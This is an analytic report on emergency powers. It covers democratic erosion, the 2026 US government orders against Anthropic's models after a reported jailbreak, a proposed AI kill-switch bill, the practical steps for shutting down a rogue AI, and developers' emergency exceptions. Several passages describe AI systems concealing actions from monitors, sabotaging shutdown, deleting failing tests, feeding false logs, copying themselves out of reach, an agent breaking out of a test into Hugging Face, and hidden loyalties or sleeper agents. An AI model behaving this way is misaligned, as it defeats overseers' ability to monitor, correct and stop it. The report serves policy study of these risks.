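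The 75% is a relative increase. For example, if 4% of democracies eroded in an ordinary year, 7% would erode in a year with an emergency. Most democracies under an emergency would still not erode that year.

A link of this size could arise even if emergencies don't cause erosion, because leaders who already want to weaken democracy may declare more emergencies. The invented figures below cover 10,000 years of democratic government across various countries, with a tenth of those years under would-be autocrats. These leaders declare an emergency in 20% of their years in office, and other leaders do so in 10%. Democracy erodes in 30% of the years under a would-be autocrat and 1% of the years under anyone else, whether or not there is an emergency.

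| | Years | Years with erosion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, would-be autocrat | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Emergency, other leader | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| **All years with an emergency** | **1,100** | **69** | **6.3%** |
| No emergency, would-be autocrat | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| No emergency, other leader | 8,100 | 81 | 1% |
| **All years without an emergency** | **8,900** | **321** | **3.6%** |

Erosion is 74% more likely in the emergency years, although emergencies have no effect in this example. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as national income, but nobody can reliably measure what each leader secretly wants.

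The other possibility is that a crisis causes both. A civil conflict may lead a government to declare an emergency and may separately make voters more willing to accept a strongman. In their 2019 version, Lührmann and Rooney allowed for something like this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

Natural disasters offer a partial test of whether declaring an emergency itself damages democracy, because politicians cannot cause an earthquake. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examined established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democracy tended to decline after governments declared emergencies over domestic events of human origin, but not after they declared them over natural disasters. If the declaration itself did the damage, democracy should have declined in both groups. The result fits the idea that the leader's motives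 or the underlying conflict matters more. It also fits a simpler explanation, that governments use narrower powers for a shorter time after a flood than after a riot.

A formal declaration is also a rough measure of emergency rule. Unless researchers record how long each emergency lasted, South Korea's six hours and Turkey's two years after a failed coup in 2016 each count as one emergency. Some leaders also get similar powers without declaring an emergency. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez issued 49 decrees under a temporary enabling law of 2000. A study that counted only formal emergencies would group those decrees with cases where no emergency powers were used, which would make emergency powers look less harmful than they are.

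### Which rules go with more harm

Bjørnskov and Voigt compared countries' emergency rules in their study of natural disasters, which covered up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on six features. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who may declare one, who must consent, and what grounds the constitution accepts. The other three concern the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press.

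Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, after allowing for the number of people affected, more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the government more extra powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this link. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear overall link to deaths, but it was associated with the harm to rights mentioned earlier, especially in severe disasters. Countries that gave their governments sweeping powers do not seem to have saved lives by doing so, which weakens the case for accepting the harm to rights.

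However, the pattern was much the same whether or not a government declared an emergency. We would expect the harm to be concentrated in years with a declaration if the extra powers did harm only when governments used them. Perhaps governments with generous emergency clauses feel free to act harshly without invoking them. Or such clauses may be common in countries where governments have always faced few limits, in which case rewriting the clause would change little. Bjørnskov and Voigt favour the view that the rules themselves affect behaviour, but countries did not adopt their rules at random, so the second explanation remains possible.

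Older studies are inconclusive. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite Davenport, who found in 1996 that governments were less willing to use repression where the constitution mentioned emergencies. They also cite Keith and Poe, who found in 2004 that tighter limits on the executive were associated with more abuse. This may be because countries with a violent past write the strictest limits, expecting trouble.

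*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all of which had been stable democracies for at least 15 years before they began to decline. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study concludes that emergencies are most dangerous when they coincide with a government's existing effort to weaken its opponents. Hungary's government rewrote the constitution's emergency provisions early in that effort, then kept one emergency or another in force from 2015. Turkey's government used its emergency to purge judges and civil servants, and held a referendum on a presidential system while the emergency restricted its critics.

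Dagan and Benvenisty found that leaders in Hungary and Turkey used emergencies to change permanent rules or remove the people who could object. Because they chose countries where democracy had already declined, their study can show how emergencies lead to harm but not how often they are harmless. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, a policy brief on Covid-19, similarly warns of leaders who take excessive measures or keep them after the danger has eased.

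Peltz found that abuse was less likely where a country had an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government. The design of the emergency provisions mattered too. The cases of Tunisia and South Korea fit these findings, though a country with a strong court and a strong opposition probably has many other defences.

Researchers are unlikely to learn from such data whether, for example, an escalating threshold works better than a fixed expiry date. Suppose democracies erode in 7% of emergency years under one rule and 4% under another. A researcher would need about 900 emergency years under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard test. Sixty democracies over 43 years provide at most 2,580 years, and Bjørnskov and Voigt's sample had emergencies in 23% of years. At that rate, there would be about 590 emergency years across all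 kinds of rule, and many would be consecutive years of the same emergency.

A longer history would help a little. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney, 2019) catalogued the formal emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012. But there were few democracies for much of that period, and an emergency in 1850 may not be much of a guide to one today, when a president can address the whole country on television and watch lawmakers climb a fence on a live broadcast.

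## Government emergency orders over AI in 2026

In 2026 the US government tried two kinds of emergency power on one AI company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February the Defense Department threatened to force Anthropic to drop its limits on what the military could do with Claude. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide for 18 days. In July two members of Congress proposed a law that would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system directly.

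The February threat was meant to compel a change, while the June order formally only stopped something. The usual argument for making it easier to stop something than to change it suggests that the June order was safer. The order was easier to reverse, but Anthropic changed its safeguards before the government withdrew the order.

### The threat to compel Anthropic

Anthropic had sold Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to agree. He warned that the government would otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act. A contract normally needs both sides to agree, and these two were deadlocked,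 but the Act would have let the government go ahead without Anthropic's approval.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act, a Korean War law, gives the president several powers over private industry in the name of national defence. The mildest, which agencies use routinely, puts government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also make a company accept and perform a contract, or allocate its services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. Administrations have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to decide how far it goes.

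The strength of the government's legal case depended on what it wanted. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service, that it never sold Claude without them, and that the Act does not clearly let the government order a new product. Rozenshtein thought that neither argument was certain to win, but that the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government.

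The Pentagon might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions. That demand would have been harder to defend because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a magistrate judge rejected. The FBI relied on a weaker law than the Pentagon would have. But forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question, because no court has settled whether a company expresses its own values when it trains a model.

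Anthropic could have challenged an order in court. Because the Act carries criminal penalties for disobedience, it would probably have complied under protest and asked for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. That delay matters more when the order is to supply an unrestricted model than when it is to shut one down, because a judge who overturns a shutdown can have the model back online the same week but cannot undo what the military has already done with an unrestricted model.

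The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work. Anthropic had kept its two limits since it entered the defence market and refused to give them up. Rozenshtein blamed Congress for leaving the rules on military AI to be settled in a dispute between the Pentagon and its supplier.

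The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In an appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) lists two such designations under separate laws. A federal court in California blocked one on 26 March while the case continued, and Anthropic challenged the other before an appeals court in Washington. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that it is hard to call a company's technology both a supply-chain risk and so essential that the government must seize the use of it. The threat did not change Anthropic's position, but a threat can put pressure on a supplier without being legally sound, because the supplier cannot be sure of winning and may face prosecution if it guesses wrong.

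### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

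The letter was what the Commerce Department calls an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Lutnick gave the military intelligence risk as his reason. News Times (2026) reported that the letter applied "until further notice," so it had no expiry date.

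A report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, prompted the letter. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the government's side as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described it. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they used export controls only after the company refused.

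Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, saying that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

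If Anthropic's tests are right, they weaken the case for the shutdown considerably. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm (C) and a needed one prevents 99 (L). Under the C/(C + L) rule, a stop is then justified if the chance that it is needed exceeds 1%. But if attackers could do nine-tenths of the damage with other models that stay online, L falls to 9.9 and the threshold rises to about 9%. Officials deciding in a hurry may not have known what attackers could do with other models, but they could have found out within days. This is an argument for a short first order and a second decision soon afterwards.

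#### Was access an export?

Commerce had never treated access to an AI model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the difficulty. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question to Fable sees only the answer, not the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that would let someone else run a copy. The department's advisory opinions had said that using software remotely was not an export. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

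The government's best reply is that a user can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because the export rules do not treat releasing the machine-readable form of a program as releasing its source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The order's breadth is also hard to justify, because it relied on a rule about the military intelligence services of named countries yet covered a Canadian programmer.

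The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a company that employed such programmers. Legion, based in San Jose, makes software for lawyers that it built on Anthropic's models. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm "existential". The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models for dangers.

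#### Who could check the order

Very few people outside the Commerce Department had a say before the order took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. Letting one customer in therefore required more checks than shutting everyone out. Such asymmetric thresholds can be defended for a brief stop, but they are harder to defend for one without an end date.

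Members of Congress could ask questions about the order but could not lift it. On 18 June a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the department names an emerging technology. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued.

Many people suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) observed that the department could end the speculation by publishing its reasons. But Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government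 also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic was therefore not the only company under pressure, although it received an order and OpenAI only a request. The public evidence doesn't settle whether officials acted out of fear, vindictiveness or both.

#### A stop that ended in a change

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick explained that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

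By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It described these commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so the government may not have demanded them, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse any demands while its best products were offline.

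The Commerce Department had no power to write Anthropic's safeguards, but it could withhold a licence until it was satisfied, which gave it strong influence over them. The key holders described earlier could use the same method to demand money from a payment service before restarting it. A government may ask for better safety instead, and the new classifier may well have been an improvement, but the method would work equally well for a worse demand. If the Pentagon had held the same power in February, it could have kept Claude offline until Anthropic dropped its limits on surveillance, without invoking the Defense Production Act.

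Kessler told the House hearing that AI companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they do not follow the president's executive order of 2 June. That order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Declining to do so looks much riskier after the shutdown.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had needed to use an export law "awkwardly" in June, and promised clear authority and a clear process. The text his office posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems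 down and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it.

**The trigger** is a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- the sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from whatever monitors it or can shut it down
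- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The second of these is a fairly clear standard, but it is met only after the disaster has happened. The last is much vaguer and sets no minimum level of harm. An AI coding system that deletes a failing test so that its software appears to work is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a system that gains access to its own weights, but does not limit the definition to them. A Secretary could therefore find a covered incident in almost any widely used model.

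Yet the trigger may miss the two events that Lieu's office gave as reasons for the bill. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where testers try to make a system misbehave. The Fable jailbreak came from researchers, and nobody had reported any deaths or large losses from it. In the other event, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could answer that the test stopped being controlled when the agent reached another company's servers. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text before another break-in happens.

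An incident must also have occurred. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of one, but only in the part about the technical abilities companies should maintain. To issue an order, a Secretary with good evidence that a system will probably cause a catastrophe tomorrow would still have to find that the system has already concealed something or pursued the wrong goal.

The Secretary declares the emergency, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The president can dismiss all of these officials, so requiring their agreement would still be a weak check on a president who wanted a company shut down.

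**The Secretary also uses the power**, ordering the company to act and then verifying that it has complied. A company that disobeys can be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in more than $20 million a day from it, so the largest developers might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a while than to comply. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to go to court.

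The Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which "may include" stopping the model from running, cutting off its users, suspending particular accounts or shutting it down. The words "may include" don't confine the Secretary to these actions, and nothing in the subsection forbids an order to retrain a model, weaken its privacy protections or install government monitoring. Courts might read the power more narrowly, because judges often interpret a general phrase in the light of the examples that follow it and have been sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague words, as in the tariff case. But a company would have to obey the order while it waited for a ruling. Replacing "may include" with "may consist only of" would limit the Secretary to the listed actions, all of which stop or restrict use of the model.

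The bill would require companies to be able to suspend the account of any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or merely of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. In an emergency order, the Secretary could use this power to remove one hacker and leave everyone else online, which is far better than a general shutdown. The Secretary could also use it against a newspaper or a campaign group, and far fewer people would notice than if a whole model were shut down.

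The bill is weakest on **how the order ends**. Subsection (c), which contains the emergency power, sets no expiry. The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but its petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to decide. If the Secretary does nothing, the petition is refused, at most a week after the original order. The company has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and doesn't specify whether it may suspend the order in the meantime, though American courts usually can. Congress receives a report, but the bill sets no deadline for it and provides for no vote on whether the shutdown should continue.

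So restarting requires the consent of the person who ordered the shutdown, unless a court intervenes. The bill sensibly requires the company to preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown would at least be reversible.

#### Who decides which companies the bill covers

As written, the bill covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. But the Secretary must update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary has to consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the technology and any other factor the Secretary thinks relevant.

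An adjustable figure is useful because training costs fall, and a fixed one would soon miss dangerous systems. But it also lets the holder of an emergency power decide who is subject to that power. The Secretary cannot change the definition of a covered incident, and the bill exempts systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use. Congress could remove most of the danger while keeping the figure adjustable by delaying any change for some months and barring its use in an emergency already under way.

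The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Broadband Breakfast's account mentions no amendments. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted the bill passed before the new Congress met in January.

### How fast should the power be?

The argument for fast authority is that a dangerous AI system can act faster than an ordinary legal process. Congressman Lieu writes in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that the OpenAI model carried out tens of thousands of actions after it left its test environment. Nobody could have held a hearing between those actions. Supporters add that no federal law requires developers to have a working off switch. Even Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair statutory process. A public law that gives a court a role is better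 than a private letter that stretches the meaning of "export".

The bill does not consistently pursue speed, however. It gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident after they learn of it. That seems too long if the first hours matter so much that a petition cannot suspend an order.

The most serious objection is political misuse, since the June order had already led people to wonder whether the government was punishing a company it disliked. Days before that order, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The bill's vague trigger offers little protection against either. A Secretary could overlook an incident at a friendly company and shut down a rival for a similar one, in an order that might be factually accurate throughout. A court reviewing that order would see only the rival's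 case, not the incident the Secretary overlooked.

Attackers might also seize the emergency controls. The bill leaves these with each company, so an attacker would have to steal the company's credentials or send it a convincing false order. The forged police requests that fooled technology companies relied on urgency and a hacked government mailbox. The bill doesn't say how a company should verify an order from the Secretary, though calling a known number would take only minutes. The damage would depend on what the controls can do. The bill asks the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to disable particular capabilities or move customers to an earlier version, and an attacker who gained those controls could change a service as well as interrupt it.

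Emergency orders also affect people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the problem of business continuity, and Legion's experience shows that the problem is real. In June, Anthropic's older models stayed online, so many customers had a fallback. The bill requires the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the technical rules, but not when issuing emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to the incident.

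Most of these objections concern how long an order lasts and what it can contain, rather than how quickly the Secretary can issue it. If orders lapsed after seven days unless a court confirmed them, the Secretary could stop a rogue system just as quickly but would have much less to bargain with.

The power to act quickly is more worrying if many governments have it. Broadband Breakfast reported that in November Lieu asked the industry whether it would rather have the federal government or 50 states set the rules. If each of 50 states could order a shutdown, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken order in a given year would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, assuming the mistakes were independent. A state's order might not affect people elsewhere, but the June order affected Americans even though it was not meant to. Lieu wants federal rules to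 be a minimum that states can exceed. A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on matters such as audits and incident reports, although according to a later summary from one of its sponsors, it would let more protective state laws stand.

### When the company cannot stop the system

An order to a developer is useful only if the developer can carry it out. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University published on 28 October, asked what would happen if officials had to cut the electricity instead. They concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully do so fast enough. Cutting the power is the last of six steps in their account:

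| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the firm using the system | The system hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it or cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has been compromised |
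| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system is running abroad |

Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on machines that officials can identify. In a catastrophe, officials might ignore the law, as Machiavelli expected. Cutting the power will not work if a system can copy itself elsewhere faster than anyone can issue an order.

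Even in the middle case, the obstacles are practical as well as legal. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the model could be running at any of many small sites. Data centres have their own generators and batteries, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, which takes time.

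The steps can also fail together. A capable system might deceive the people who monitor it, threaten those who could shut it down, and break into the computers that would carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues therefore warn against treating several simultaneous failures as an unlikely coincidence, because a hostile system would try to cause all of them. Assuming that seven key holders fail independently is the same mistake.

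The Brown report also criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The AI Kill Switch Act does better, since it would make developers maintain a working switch, but the switch covers only the third step. In the report's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The firm controls that copy of the model, and the original developer does not. But the firm would probably earn far less than the $500 million at which the bill starts to apply, so the Secretary would have nobody to send the order to.

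## How emergency exceptions to an AI developer's change controls could be abused

A government can order a developer to shut down a model, but the developer normally decides how to change it. The developer's change controls are its rules on who may make changes and what approvals and checks they need. They cover the model's trained parameters, the written instructions that guide its behaviour, safeguards such as the classifier Anthropic added to Fable in June, and the monitoring that records what the model and staff do. Someone who can change any of these without approval can alter what the model does or stop others from noticing.

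Nobody has publicly documented a developer using an emergency to take personal control of its models. The concern is based on the developers' own rules and on what people have done with similar powers elsewhere.

### Who approves what

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who implements the policy, make most of the company's final decisions about catastrophic risk. Staff write a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. The two officers approve the report and decide whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five trustees. The board must approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

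The policy does not specify who may dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can, the officer's signature may be no more independent than that of a Weimar chancellor, whom the president could dismiss.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law. Various senior staff can propose changes to it, and the legal department is in charge of the process. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI publishes these changes within 30 days, so a change could be in force for a month before outsiders read it.

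Both companies also restrict access to the parameters. OpenAI's controls on unreleased models include approval by several people and detailed logs. In 2024 Anthropic published plans to grant only temporary access, with the fewest permissions possible, to employees who give a reason and get approval. This resembles break-glass access, except that someone has to approve it beforehand.

### Which exceptions exist

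The first version of Anthropic's policy promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, but allowed for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency (Anthropic, 2023). Its example was a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

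The clause left out most of the five parts of an override. It gave an example of a trigger but did not define one, and it did not name who would declare the emergency. It set no limit on the loosening and no end date. Anthropic had to consult governments but did not need their agreement.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has no such clause. One is also less necessary now because the ordinary rules are more flexible. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its recommended safety standards regardless of what its rivals do, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. But if the risk from rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. Citing a dangerous rival therefore raises the approval threshold, whereas in 2023 it could have lowered the safety standard. However,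 the chief executive and the officer approve the report's wording, and could avoid this requirement by presenting the argument about rivals as a minor one.

A smaller exception remains, because Anthropic may depart from the safeguards described in each risk report if it tracks the departures and discloses the noteworthy ones, generally in a later report. It promises a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but makes no such promise about temporary ones. A temporary change could begin and end before anyone outside the company learned of it.

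In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are much tighter than Anthropic's were in 2023, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. If several developers adopted the same provision, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said that the company would revise the framework.

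Anthropic's shareholders have had a way to override the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

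Anthropic's 2026 share offering changed who holds the votes. One special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, the people the Trust is meant to check can override it without an emergency, as long as they act together.

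OpenAI's newest emergency power can only stop research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software checks a job's permission each time the job requests more output from the model, and blocks the request if somebody has marked the job as stopped. The delay arises because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. Jobs also stop if the Control Room fails, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. An attacker who disabled it could therefore interrupt OpenAI's research but could not keep a model running that way.

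OpenAI also expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority monitoring alert about it is a false alarm. This fits the C/(C + L) rule, since pausing one research job for an hour does little harm compared with letting an attack continue.

Longer stops depend on the company's own judgment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model at the highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but Fortune (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted other work one job at a time. Anthropic's current policy likewise lets the company pause whenever it sees fit.

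The exceptions compare as follows:

| Exception | Stops or changes | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause | Changes safety limits | Anthropic, after consulting governments | No date set; absent from version 3.4 |
| Anthropic's temporary departures from its safeguards | Changes safeguards | Anthropic | No date set |
| OpenAI's adjustment to a rival | Changes safeguards | OpenAI | No date set |
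| Overruling Anthropic's Trust | Changes who approves | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | Does not expire |
| Anthropic's freedom to pause | Stops | Anthropic | When Anthropic chooses |
| OpenAI's central halt | Stops | OpenAI's staff and monitoring software | When OpenAI lets the job resume |

Most of these stops are reversible, but Anthropic's 2023 policy included an irreversible one, deleting a model's parameters. Senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would decide whether to do this if a model turned out to have passed the next danger level during training.

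The published rules reveal much less about what staff may change in the first hours of an incident. OpenAI has an incident response plan, and its framework lets response teams act to contain the problem but does not specify whether they may skip normal approvals. An emergency exception is most likely to be in internal incident procedures, which outsiders cannot examine.

### Systems loyal to their owners

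The most serious abuse would be to make AI systems loyal to the people who run the company. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Rulers have always depended on soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going. A leader who can replace these people with loyal AI systems no longer needs their support.

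A hidden loyalty might begin with an ordinary business decision. In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The system would therefore obey an instruction to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, unless a law forbade it.

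A model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to its successors, until an army or a government used one of them. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that hidden loyalties are technically possible, although a laboratory demonstration falls far short of an actual coup.

Their forecast depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, which they acknowledged was far beyond the systems of April 2025. The gap has since narrowed quickly in hacking. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks, and it expected models to do most of its security work soon. The full scenario also requires armies or governments to hand over important work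 to such systems, which they could still refuse to do.

Davidson and colleagues accept that there is a real risk that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might first remove the safeguards. They reply that no leader acting alone could remove government oversight, and that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. They want developers' security to hold even against senior executives. Anthropic recommends something similar once AI can automate research, including controls on the chief executive, but as an industry-wide standard that it does not commit to meeting alone.

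An emergency exception could give a leader that opportunity, because it relaxes several controls at once for a reason that everybody accepts.

### A hypothetical emergency

Suppose a developer normally requires a separate team to review any change to its main model, and then five of seven senior people to approve it. In an emergency, the chief executive and the head of security may approve a change together and postpone the review. The emergency lasts until they declare it over.

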